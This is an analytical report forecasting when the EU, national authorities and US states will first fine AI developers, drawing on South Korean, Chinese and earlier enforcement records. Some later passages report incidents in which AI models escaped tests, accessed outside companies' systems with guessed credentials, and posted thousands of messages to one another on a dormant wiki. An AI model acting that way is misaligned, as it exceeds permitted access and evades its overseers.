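South Korea has already fined AI companies under its privacy law. In April 2021 the privacy regulator ordered Scatter Lab, the start-up behind the chatbot Iruda, to pay 103.3 million won for misusing personal data, more than three times the AI Basic Act's maximum fine. In July 2023 it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won after a ChatGPT data leak.

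### How the ministry postponed fines

The grace period was broadened to cover more than fines as the start date approached. In September 2025 the ministry planned to defer only fines, for at least a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. On 29 October the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government was considering deferring investigations too, to ease the burden on start-ups. A lawmaker, Hwang Jeonga, wanted start-ups to have a three-year grace period, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*. The summary of the ministry's November announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, still mentioned only fines. By the day before the Act took effect, the deferral also covered investigations. According to Shin & Kim, it covers corrective orders too.

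Companies had pressed for more time. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups that Lee cites, 98% did not feel ready to comply. At least one lawmaker had proposed delaying the law until January 2029. As a compromise, the ministry let the law start on time but postponed fines. It sought an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to ministry documents quoted in IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

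The ministry can still investigate in exceptional cases, such as a death or a human rights violation. A first investigation before late January 2027 would therefore most likely follow a serious incident rather than an employer or website forgetting a label.

The 318 days without a fine are almost no evidence of how strict the ministry will be later. A calculation of hazard rates is fairer if it counts South Korea's time only from the day the grace period ends, rather than treating the country as a regulator that tried for a year and fined nobody. The same applies to any American state whose attorney general has promised a court not to enforce a law yet.

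### What could happen from January 2027

The grace period will ordinarily end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, but the ministry has not announced a firm date for fines to begin. It has committed only to "at least a year", so it could wait longer. IAPP calls the grace period "multi-year", which may turn out to be right.

One reason to expect a longer wait is that the ministry is still revising its guideline on which systems count as high-impact AI, and it would be awkward to punish a company for misreading the guideline in the meantime. The ministry hopes to finish in January 2027 or, at the latest, in the first half of that year, according to Seoul Shinmun's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).

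The uncertainty shows in the 461 online queries that the ministry's help desk had received by late September 2026. 조 reports that 212 concerned the transparency duties and 117 high-impact AI, together 71% of the total. The labelling duty may also change, because a bill before the National Assembly would divide it between the companies that develop AI models and those that build services on them.

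A bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications might argue that the Act does not cover it. Lending is one of the listed areas, and a wrong score can stop someone from buying a home. But the Act regulates companies that "provide" AI, and the bank could say that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, raised this example at a seminar. She did not accept that such a bank is exempt, but she wanted the law to rule out the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic may make a similar argument about internal use in Europe.

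Sources also disagree on whether human involvement keeps an AI system out of the high-impact group. According to Digital Today, AI doesn't count as high-impact if a person intervenes in the final decision. A lawyer at Yoon & Yang takes a stricter view in the column 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. If an AI ranks job applicants and a manager copies the ranking, the manager's signature is unlikely to take the system out of the high-impact group. The stricter view makes more sense, since otherwise any company could avoid the duties by adding an approval step.

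This uncertainty does not prevent the ministry from fining a large foreign company that has failed to appoint a representative. Officials would need to check only the company's size, whether it has a Korean office and whether it has appointed one. The ministry could therefore end the grace period for the simpler duties first. Lee recommends phased enforcement, with higher penalties, instead of a general extension.

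Companies may also ask whether the ministry can later fine them for breaches in 2026. The Yoon & Yang lawyer points out that the government has suspended the sanctions but not the duties, and advises companies to keep a written record of why they decided a system was not high-impact. A fine for a breach in 2026 would be easier to defend than an EU fine for conduct before August 2026, because the Korean Act already provided for fines then. But a company could reply that it relied on the ministry's public promise, so a cautious ministry would start with breaches that continue after the grace period.

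Companies may worry more about lawsuits than about the postponed fine. Edaily's *AI 사고, 과태료 3000만원이 문제가 아니다”…집단소송 대비해야* (2026) warns that damages claims and class actions over harm from high-impact AI could cost far more than the 30 million won fine.

### China: registration first, orders afterwards

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since 15 August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers must keep illegal content out of their output and use training data from lawful sources. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, counted 346 registered services by the end of March 2025.

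Registration gives officials an easy ground for action because they can check whether a chatbot is on the list before examining its output. The requirement also lets them stop a service before it reaches the public, whereas the European Commission normally acts after a product has launched.

The April 2023 draft of the measures included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about $14,000. The CAC and the other ministries dropped the fines from the final version. Officials instead apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or the breach is serious, they can suspend the service.

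Separate Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Providers must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible or audible one. Platforms must check what users upload for hidden labels and warn viewers when content appears to come from AI. These rules also leave the penalties to other laws.

App stores can enforce such rules before officials take any public action. About two weeks before the 2023 measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. No regulator had taken a formal step, but the effect on developers was much the same as a removal order.

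One of the earliest known penalties on a named service came around June 2024, about ten months after the rules began to apply. The internet office of Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing in south-western China, acted against Kaishanhou, an AI writing website that had generated prohibited content. The office issued a warning, ordered the operator to improve its checks, and suspended the AI writing function for 15 days, but did not impose a fine. Local offices publish many of their own notices, so there may be an earlier case that attracted no national attention.

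Ten months is not especially fast, since Austria issued its first GDPR fine sooner and the SEC took about as long to issue its first penalty under the marketing rule. China's first enforcement actions look quick mainly because a warning or a short suspension counts as a completed case, while the Commission's DSA cases continue until the company is fined or makes commitments.

China stands out more for the number of actions it has taken. In April 2025 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included unregistered services, tools for undressing people in photographs and lessons on making illegal deepfakes. On 20 June the CAC announced that officials had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of illegal or harmful content and dealt with more than 3,700 accounts.

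The 3,500 products include AI agents and mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one. The removed items are posts and files, and most have no equivalent in a European list of enforcement cases. The notice does not give a separate decision with evidence and reasons for each product, so outsiders cannot tell how many operators broke the generative AI measures and how many broke some other law.

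China's penalties may not stay small. Amendments to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allow fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases. If the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) uses that power against an AI company, the fine will come under this older law, not the AI rules.

### Two meanings of "unenforced"

South Korea's AI law is unenforced in the sense that nobody has been punished under it. But the ministry announced in advance that it would postpone fines, so their absence is weak evidence that the law has failed. China does enforce its AI rules, though not through large fines. A 15-day suspension can cost a small website more than a fine, and removal from an app store can end a business.

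The Korean case is most useful for forecasting dates in Europe and the United States. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, Colorado replaced its law before enforcing it, and South Korea kept its law but deferred the sanctions. Governments that have just passed an AI law evidently find it easy to give companies more time. A forecast that starts from the official date should therefore allow for a substantial chance of postponement, especially where the duties are vague and many small companies have to comply. Postponement is less likely for the EU's rules on AI models, because the AI Office has already begun sending formal requests. The Korean maximum fine does not help predict the size of a European one.

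Chinese enforcement lags are a poor base rate for predicting when OpenAI or Anthropic will be fined. The CAC's local offices can act with far less procedure than the Commission or an American attorney general, who often needs a judge's approval for a penalty. Many of the Chinese cases also concern political or sexual content that American law would protect or leave to other authorities.

The Chinese record is more relevant to Europe's national authorities. Like the first GDPR fines, the Kaishanhou penalty came from a local office and fell on a little-known operator. If European authorities follow the same pattern under the AI Act, their first public decisions may be warnings or orders to switch a system off, which a forecast limited to fines would miss.

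## When the first fines are likely to come

The table compares the main lags from the earlier cases. They run from under four months to more than three years, so a forecast depends heavily on which earlier case an AI case resembles. Where no fine is known, the table gives the time elapsed up to 6 December 2026, which is a minimum for the lag.

| Enforcer and law | First fine or penalty | The clock starts at | Lag |
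|---|---|---|---|
| **One central enforcer** | | | |
| Commission, DMA | Apple and Meta | start of duties and fining power | 412 days |
| Commission, DSA | X | start of duties and fining power | about 27 months |
| Commission, AI Act (models) | none | start of fining power | over 126 days |
| **National authorities** | | | |
| GDPR, quickest country | Austrian betting café | application date | 110 days |
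| GDPR, half of EU countries | various | application date | almost 13 months |
| GDPR, Ireland's first cross-border fine | Twitter | application date | 31 months |
| GDPR, Italy | OpenAI | opening of investigation | 19 months |
| AI Act (bans) | none known | start of fining power | over 491 days |
| **American agencies, states and cities** | | | |
| SEC, marketing rule | Titan | application date | 290 days |
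| Federal Reserve, Volcker Rule | Deutsche Bank | application date | 639 days |
| California, privacy law | Sephora | start of enforcement | 784 days |
| California, SB 53 | none known | start of enforcement | over 339 days |
| New York City, hiring law | none known | start of enforcement | over 1,250 days |

The three groups work differently, so averaging the whole table would be a mistake. The Commission picks a few large targets and has to write decisions that will survive in court. It announces when it opens a case, so forecasters can time its cases from that date.

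With national authorities, a forecast depends on how many countries are able to fine as much as on how fast each one works.

American agencies often announce the charges and the penalty together, so outsiders can only measure the time between the law taking effect and the announcement. That time depends partly on whether a company is willing to settle.

### A yearly rate from six cases

The Commission's past cases are the closest match for a fine on a model developer, and six of them illustrate the method. It fined Apple and Meta under the DMA after 394 days each, Temu after 574, X after 718 and Google, over search, after 850. Its case against Meta over scam advertising had gone 950 days without a fine by 6 December 2026.

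The six cases lasted a total of 3,880 days, or 10.6 years, and produced five fines, a rate of 0.47 per case-year. If that rate were constant throughout a case, the chance of a fine within a year of opening would be 1 − e^(−0.47), or 38%.

None of the five fines came that fast. The procedure takes time, so the rate of fines stays close to zero at first, as it did under the GDPR.

The six cases are also a biased sample, since five were included only because they ended in a fine. The Commission has opened at least 23 proceedings under the DSA and the DMA that could lead to a fine. Together they have produced seven fines in 36.1 case-years, or 0.19 per case-year, less than half the first figure.

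Euronews reported that the Commission counted nine new DSA proceedings in 2024, but the 23 include only seven from that year, probably because Meta's two cases each concern both Facebook and Instagram. Calvet-Bademunt (2024), in *Digital Services Act Roundup*, counts the Meta proceedings as two cases, as do the calculations here.

### Adding the open cases

A Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard tool for data of this kind, uses each open case for as long as it has lasted. At each age at which a case ended, the method divides the number of fines by the number of cases that reached that age still open. The four pornography cases were 558 days old on 6 December, so they count among the cases that passed day 394 without a fine. They leave the calculation before day 574 because their outcome by then is not yet known.

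Two of the 23 proceedings ended without a fine. The Commission accepted TikTok's commitments over TikTok Lite on day 105 and closed the case on Apple's browser choices on day 394. The table below counts these closures as a competing outcome, so their share of the probability can no longer go to a fine. An ordinary Kaplan–Meier curve would treat them as open cases that might still produce one.

| Day | Cases still open and observed | Fines | Closed without a fine | Chance of a fine by this day |
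|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 394 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 11% |
| 574 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 19% |
| 718 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| 850 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 45% |
| 858 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 54% |

On day 105, one of 22 cases closed, which leaves a 95% chance that a case is still open. On day 394, the Commission fined two of the 17 remaining companies, so the chance of a fine by then is 0.95 × 2/17, or 11%. It also closed one case that day, and together the fines and the closure lowered the chance that a case is still open to 79%. On day 574, it fined one of the ten remaining companies, which adds 0.79 × 1/10, or 8 percentage points, to the chance of a fine.

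By day 858, a case has a 54% chance of having ended in a fine, a 10% chance of having closed without one and a 36% chance of still being open. If the two closures were counted as open cases, the chance of a fine would be 60%. Counting the four pornography cases as one makes almost no difference.

The open cases affect the estimate most in the first two years. In the six-case example, 67% of cases had ended in a fine by day 718, but the figure is 27% when all 23 proceedings are included.

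Four cases have lasted longer than 858 days and all are still open, so this record cannot show whether very old cases usually end in a fine. One of the four is TikTok's main case, which counts as open because the commitments of December 2025 covered only the advertising archive. A younger case, on Google's treatment of news publishers, may become the third to close without a fine. Google changed the disputed policy in August 2026 to avert one, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026).

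To make forecasting easier, it is reasonable to simplify the curve to no fines in a proceeding's first year and a rate of 0.46 fines per case-year after that. The 23 proceedings add up to 20.8 case-years in their first year, with no fines, and 15.3 case-years after it, with seven fines.

### Dates for a case opened in December 2026

If the Commission opens proceedings on 15 December 2026 and the case ends in a fine, the past lags translate into these dates:

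- January 2028 at the pace of Apple and Meta under the DMA (394 days)
- July 2028 at the pace of Temu (574 days)
- December 2028 at the pace of X (718 days)
- April 2029 at the pace of Google and AliExpress (850 and 858 days)

An opening in late January would move each date by about six weeks.

A rough estimate for the first fine on a model provider is November 2028, because the first DSA fine came about 27 months after the fining power began. Matching the DMA's 412 days would require a fine by September 2027, which is already unrealistic. The Commission opened its first DMA cases 18 days after the duties began, whereas the AI Office had opened none after 126 days. A case opened on 15 December would have to finish in 277 days to meet that date, faster than any of the seven cases that ended in a fine.

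A forecast of when a fine will be final should allow years for appeals. The Commission fined Google over Android in 2018, and the Court of Justice dismissed the last appeal on 2 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026).

### What could make an AI case faster or slower

The AI Office has already sent OpenAI and Anthropic its questions, which should save some time once a case opens. The Google search case suggests the saving will be modest, because collecting answers took only a fifth of the time between opening the case and the decision. According to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), officials sent four requests for information after opening the case, and Google's parent company sent its last reply on day 168. The preliminary findings came 191 days later, and the decision came 491 days after that.

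The procedure is also new, which could slow the first case. Nobody has yet written preliminary findings on a model provider or tested the rule that gives unredacted evidence only to a company's outside advisers. But the first DSA case, against X, took 140 fewer days than the later one against AliExpress.

Constantin reports a dispute over whether the Act covers these incidents, and that is a better reason to expect delay. Officials may need extra months to find a breach that does not depend on how the dispute is resolved. They also have more reason to accept commitments if they fear losing in court.

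Staffing supports the same conclusion. The Commission hired 51 people for the DSA in 2024 alone, according to Euronews, and it had already opened its first case by then. The AI Office's whole evaluation unit has 36 people, by Stan's count.

The Commission faces political pressure both to impose fines and to hold back. The US government opposes European fines on American companies, although the Commission has imposed several. In the European Parliament, Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Commission will probably open a case quickly but take longer to decide it, since opening a case satisfies Parliament and provokes little opposition from Washington.

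A fine for a bad answer to a request for information could come much sooner than one for an unsafe model, because a bad answer is easier to prove. A precedent comes from merger control, where the Commission fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017 for misleading it about the WhatsApp takeover, 149 days after sending its formal objections. At that pace, a case opened in early 2027 could end the same year.

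The first fine is still unlikely to be for a bad answer to an information request. None of the seven DSA and DMA fines was for one, although the Commission sent about 100 requests under the DSA in 2024 alone. Companies with large legal departments usually correct an answer when officials query it. The chance of such a fine on a model provider by the end of 2027 is perhaps 3%.

### The first Commission fine on a model developer

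The table covers a scenario in which the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 January 2027, late in the period that Bloomberg's sources gave, as Stanciuc reports. It applies the rule above, with no fine in the first year and a rate of 0.46 afterwards, and allows for cases that close without a fine.

| By the end of | Fine in one given case | Fine in at least one of two independent cases |
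|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 0% |
| 2028 | 33% | 55% |
| 2029 | 53% | 78% |
| 2030 | 66% | 88% |

The two cases would not be independent, because the same officials would work on both and the same answer on the research exemption could decide both. But the companies may respond differently, as Apple and Google did under the DMA. The midpoint between the two columns is a fair compromise, which gives a 44% chance by the end of 2028, 66% by the end of 2029 and 77% by the end of 2030.

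These figures should be lowered because the Commission may open proceedings late or not at all, the exemption is disputed, and the staff is small. Lowering the 2028 figure by about a third seems right, which brings the estimate to 30%. The reduction should be smaller for later years, since a six-month delay matters less over four years than over two.

Cases against other developers also become more likely over time. A year after the first platforms came under the DSA's strictest rules, the Commission had sent requests to 23 services and opened proceedings against four, according to Cullen International (2024). If it opened proceedings against the same share of the 30 or so AI companies that received requests in August, about five would face them. The estimates for 2029 and 2030 are therefore 55% and 70%.

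The estimate for 2027 is 4%, and most of that is the chance of a fine over a bad answer. The estimated chance of a first fine reaches 50% in autumn 2029, later than every date in the list above. Those dates come only from cases that ended in a fine, while the estimate also allows for cases that take a long time or settle.

### The first national fine under the AI Act

National authorities could act sooner because there are more of them and they can choose small, simple cases. The chance that a given country issues a fine in a given year must be much lower than the 39% in the GDPR's first year, since few businesses do anything the Act bans.

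If ten countries can issue fines throughout 2027 and each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one fine is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 65%. The figure of ten is an assumption, slightly above the nine countries that an unofficial count in April 2026 listed as finished or close. The estimate of 50% by the end of 2027 is between these two results.

The transparency duties are a reason to estimate a higher chance of a fine than the past 16 months suggest. They have applied only since August 2026, and an unlabelled deepfake is easier to find than an employer who uses AI to read workers' emotions.

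The DSA's early record at national level is a reason for caution about expecting early fines. Nine months after the DSA began to apply to ordinary platforms, national enforcement was "still very limited" because countries had been slow to implement it, according to the European Parliament's *Enforcing the Digital Services Act* (2024). The Commission had begun infringement procedures against several of them. Many countries are also late in implementing the AI Act.

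The chance rises to 75% by the end of 2028, as more countries finish their laws and the high-risk duties begin to apply.

### The first penalty under a state frontier AI law

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. A year without a penalty under such laws would not be unusual, since California's privacy law took 784 days to produce its first.

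Using only the privacy law as a comparison overstates the chance of a penalty, because that law did lead to penalties. New York City's hiring law, Utah's AI law, Texas's TRAIGA and SB 53 have led to no known penalties. Adding the privacy law's 784 days gives about ten years of enforcement across the five laws and one first penalty, or 0.1 a year per law. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three frontier laws leads to a first penalty would be 26% during 2027 and 45% by the end of 2028.

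Both figures are probably too high, because most of the comparison laws apply to thousands of businesses, while the frontier laws bind only a few very large developers. Attorneys general can also punish the same conduct under consumer law, and a federal lawsuit could suspend enforcement for months. But a late incident report is easy to prove, and a developer with revenue above $500 million might pay up to $1 million to end the matter. Together, these factors suggest a 10% chance of a first fine by the end of 2027 and a 25% chance by the end of 2028. A settlement counts if the company pays a penalty under the frontier law itself.

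### The estimates together

The percentages below are this report's own estimates as of 6 December 2026. Each is the chance that the event will have happened by the end of the year shown. The ranges in brackets show how much each estimate could reasonably change under different assumptions about the reference class. They are not statistical confidence intervals.

| By the end of | Commission fines a model developer under the AI Act | A national authority fines anyone under the AI Act | A developer pays a penalty under a state frontier AI law |
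|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% (2–8%) | 50% (30–70%) | 10% (4–20%) |
| 2028 | 30% (18–45%) | 75% (55–90%) | 25% (12–40%) |
| 2029 | 55% (38–70%) | 85% (70–95%) | 40% (22–58%) |
| 2030 | 70% (52–85%) | 90% (78–97%) | 50% (30–70%) |

The chance that an event happens in a particular year is the difference between two rows. The Commission's first fine is about equally likely to come in 2028 (26%) and 2029 (25%). There is a 30% chance that it comes after 2030 or never.

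If the Commission opened proceedings before the end of January, the estimated chance of it issuing a fine by the end of 2028 would rise to only about 35%, because the estimate already assumes that proceedings will probably open. Preliminary findings by the end of 2027 would make a fine by the end of 2028 more likely than not, since the three DSA fines came 304 to 511 days after the preliminary findings.

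### Public forecasts

Manifold's market stood at 63% in May 2026, far above these estimates, but its rules require only a formal request for information, not a fine.

Metaculus's question on whether the EU would impose a DMA fine in the last quarter of 2025 is a better test of base rates. The Commission had issued DMA fines in one of the six previous full quarters in which the law's duties applied, which gives a starting estimate of 17%. It issued no DMA fine that quarter, but it did fine X under the DSA. A forecaster who had grouped the two laws together would have wrongly expected a DMA fine.

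Lawyers have mostly commented on whether the AI Act applies, not on when a fine will come. Barry Scannell's view is that the Act does not cover testing. If he is right, a fine for the break-ins is unlikely, though the same is not necessarily true for other breaches.

### Are seven fines enough for a forecast?

The Commission announced the seven fines on only five days, so any percentage based on them is very uncertain. If we treat the fines as five separate events, a standard 95% interval for the rate after the first year runs from 0.11 to 0.76 a year. The chance of a fine during a case's second year could then be from 10% to 53%.

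That range still rules out the popular expectation that OpenAI is almost certain to be fined within two years of its case opening, unless its case is very unlike the others. The evidence is clearer for the first year. There were no fines in 20.8 case-years, so the upper limit of the rate is roughly 3 divided by 20.8, or 0.14 a year, which means the chance of a fine in the first year is at most 13%. The true limit is somewhat higher because the cases are not fully independent, but a fine within a year of opening would still be a surprise.

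The method can also be tested on the past. On 6 December 2025, a forecaster would have known of three fines in 5.9 case-years after the first anniversary, a rate of 0.51 fines per case per year. Applying that rate to the cases then open would have given a forecast of between four and five fines over the next 12 months. The Commission issued four: one against Temu, one against AliExpress and two against Google.

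One successful test may be luck, and the two Google fines came on the same day. The method also did not help predict which companies would be fined. TikTok's main case was the oldest one open at the time, and a year later it still had not led to a fine.

More DSA and DMA cases would narrow the statistical range, but forecasters would still have to judge whether a dispute over an escaped AI agent belongs in the same class as one over an app store. That judgement accounts for most of the width of the ranges in the table. Declining to give a number would not avoid it, because a developer that sets aside no money for a fine in 2028 is already acting as if the chance were low.

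## Who is likely to be fined first, and for what

The Commission will probably impose its first fine under the AI Act on a famous company, and a national authority will probably impose its first on a little-known one. In both cases, the breach is likely to be one officials can prove from documents or by using the product.

### Fourteen first fines

The table classifies 14 first fines on companies and other organisations from the earlier cases. "Procedure" covers duties to publish, report, file or keep records and policies. "Substantive" covers how an organisation treats people, data or markets. The shares of the cap are estimates based on company accounts. Most American laws set penalties per violation, with no fixed total.

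| Fined | Target | How the evidence emerged | Duty | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting café (GDPR, Austria) | small | unclear | mixed | 0.02% |
| Barreiro hospital (GDPR, Portugal) | small | complaint | substantive | 2% |
| Knuddels (GDPR, Germany) | small | own disclosure | substantive | 0.2% |
| Google (GDPR, France) | famous | complaint | mixed | about 1% |
| Twitter (GDPR, Ireland) | famous | own disclosure | procedure | about 1% |
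| X (DSA) | famous | regulator's inquiry | mostly procedure | not public |
| Apple (DMA) | famous | regulator's inquiry | substantive | 1.5% |
| Meta (DMA) | famous | regulator's inquiry | substantive | 1.4% |
| Titan (marketing rule) | small | unclear | mixed | no fixed cap |
| Capital One (CFPB) | famous | inspection | substantive | no fixed cap |
| 27 firms (Form CRS) | small | inspection | procedure | no fixed cap |
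| Deutsche Bank (Volcker Rule) | famous | own disclosure | procedure | no fixed cap |
| Panther (spoofing ban) | small | unclear | substantive | no fixed cap |
| Sephora (California privacy law) | famous | regulator's inquiry | mixed | no fixed cap |

Eight of the 14 targets were famous, but this overstates how often fame matters, because well-known cases are better documented. Of the 18 countries with a recorded first GDPR fine by late 2019, only France had fined a global technology company. All three of the Commission's targets were famous because the DSA's strictest rules and the DMA apply only to very large companies.

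Regulators found the evidence themselves in six cases, the target disclosed it in three and a complaint led to it in two.

Of the 14 cases, four were mainly about procedure, six were about substance and four were mixed, so the common belief that first fines punish paperwork is only half right. A better generalisation is that none of the cases depended on showing that a company had misjudged a future risk. The Deutsche Bank case came closest, because the bank's analysis of client demand was weak.

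In all seven cases where the share of the cap can be estimated, the fine was 2% of the maximum or less.

### What the X and Temu decisions add

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) divides X's €120 million fine into €45 million for the misleading checkmark, €35 million for the advertising archive and €40 million for obstructing researchers. The Commission described the archive and researcher-access duties as procedural but fined X almost as much for breaching each of them as for deceiving its users, so a procedural breach does not guarantee a token fine. The Commission did not publish the decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released it, as *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) explains.

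X argued that the DSA was too new and too vague to justify a fine. The Commission replied that companies must work out their duties from the day those duties apply, and that a law's novelty can reduce a fine but not rule one out. The Commission will probably give model providers the same answer.

Temu is the main exception to the pattern. It received the second DSA fine, for a poor risk assessment, which the European Commission called a "particularly serious" breach. Officials used the test purchases and data from customs and product-safety authorities, which showed high rates of illegal goods. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, sees the case as part of a broader shift towards examining how companies justify their own assessments. The AI Office can learn from the Temu case, so its first fine is more likely to concern risk assessment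 than the first DSA fine was.

Temu also faced a more typical first case. According to PPC Land, it paid $2 million in the first case under America's INFORM Act, which requires marketplaces to collect and verify information about their larger sellers.

### Why regulators pick easy cases, and why they may not

Landes (1971), in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts*, modelled a prosecutor with a limited budget who wants the largest total of sentences, each weighted by the chance of conviction. The same reasoning applies to fines. Suppose an agency has 20 specialists. An easy case needs five of them and has a 90% chance of producing a €50 million fine that survives in court. A hard case needs all 20 and has a 40% chance of producing a €200 million fine. The hard case is worth more on average (€80 million against €45 million) but less per specialist (€4 million against €9 million).

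An agency with four such easy cases should therefore take those, but one with only a single easy case would gain more from the hard case. The AI Office supervises so few companies that it may run out of easy cases quickly.

Losing a first case also harms a regulator more than losing a tenth, because the judgment can restrict every later case. If a court ruled that the AI Act never covers testing, the Commission could no longer argue that it does against any developer.

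Officials may also think about their careers when choosing cases. Glaeser, Kessler and Piehl (2000), in *What Do Prosecutors Maximize?*, studied American drug cases that either state or federal prosecutors could take. They concluded that some federal prosecutors seemed to be trying mainly to reduce crime and others to advance their careers. An ambitious official can have reason to pursue a famous defendant even when the case is hard.

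The first company fined may be the least cooperative one, not the one with the worst incident. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommended that regulators start with persuasion and turn to heavier penalties when a company does not respond. The SEC did roughly this with Form CRS, and the AI Office has promised a staged approach.

Fining a prominent company first could deter others. In its decision to fine X, the European Commission wrote that a fine must also discourage other companies covered by the DSA. If regulators first fined an obscure developer, OpenAI could argue that its own case was different. But fining a famous company can bring political trouble. After the fine on X, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio posted that it was akin to an attack on the American people, according to Fortune (2025).

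The Commission can get much of both benefits by fining a famous company for the part of the case that is easiest to prove. It did this with X, and this is the approach it is most likely to take with OpenAI.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

To fine a developer over a testing incident, the Commission would have to prove that the Act covered the model, that the developer broke a specific duty and that it acted at least negligently. On the first point, the Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on advanced models run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement, though a court may disagree.

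Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raised with Soares the question of whether an AI company should likewise be able to argue that it did not want an incident to happen. That would not be enough under Article 101, because a developer can be negligent without wanting any harm, so officials would look at what it did to contain the model.

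OpenAI is the most likely target because the Commission could also accuse it of failing to report incidents. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, which *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues was reportable. But in May its models had also escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. Soares recounts that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report on that incident.

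In another incident, OpenAI's agents spent two months on a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. OpenAI did file a report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before disclosing it publicly.

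To prove a reporting breach, officials would need to show what happened, when OpenAI learned of it and when it reported it. They could get the dates from internal messages. It would be harder to show that each incident was "serious", which under the Act generally means grave harm to people, property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. Posts on an abandoned wiki may not qualify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident does not fit neatly into either reporting category in the code of practice.

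A missing report also gives the Commission a legal advantage. The RubyGems incident took place in May, before the Commission could impose fines, but if OpenAI still owed a report in August, that failure continued after the fining power began.

Anthropic is less exposed because it is not known to have committed a comparable reporting failure. Google became a candidate in September, when it disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. The Commission would have to prove much the same things against Google as against Anthropic.

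### Missing training summaries

The easiest breach to prove is a missing summary of training data. When enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted the missing summaries. The Commission has asked providers that have not published one to be more transparent. In March, an AI Office official had complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including in these summaries (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

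Officials would need to show that a company provides a general-purpose model in the EU, that its summary is due and that it has not published one. Some of the 20 may not be in breach yet, because providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. A provider can also end most of the dispute by publishing a summary. The likely target is therefore a company that ignores the Commission's letters, perhaps one with little business in Europe.

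A company can decline to sign the code of practice, as Meta did, without breaching the law. It may show in other ways that it meets its duties, and the Commission would have to prove that those ways fall short. That takes more work than comparing a signatory's conduct with its promises.

### Smaller targets for national authorities

The maker of a "nudification" tool may advertise what the tool is for, so officials would mainly need to show that the maker offers it in the EU. Finding out who runs the service is often harder, and an authority may be unable to collect a fine from an anonymous operator abroad.

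To fine an organisation for publishing an unlabelled deepfake, the authority must show that AI made or altered the content, that the content could pass for real and that the organisation did not disclose the use of AI. The disclosure duty is lighter for satire and art, so a misleading advertisement would make a better first case than a comedy video. If the complaint is that an AI tool fails to mark its output, officials can test the tool themselves.

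An employer that uses banned emotion recognition on its staff may be easier to fine than a nudification service, because the software's manual and settings may be enough to prove the violation and the employer has a known address. But few people outside the company will see the software.

### Developers under American state laws

To penalise a frontier developer for a late report, an attorney general would have to prove that the law covers the incident, when the developer discovered it, and that the deadline passed. The dates are simple to establish, but the law covers a narrow range of incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover the recent OpenAI incidents. If he is right, a missing registration or safety framework is at least as likely as a late report to lead to the first penalty.

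A developer could also be fined for breaking its own framework. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of this, the company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report, according to Fortune (2026). An attorney general would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI's reading was wrong, which the ambiguous wording would make harder.

### How large the first fine might be

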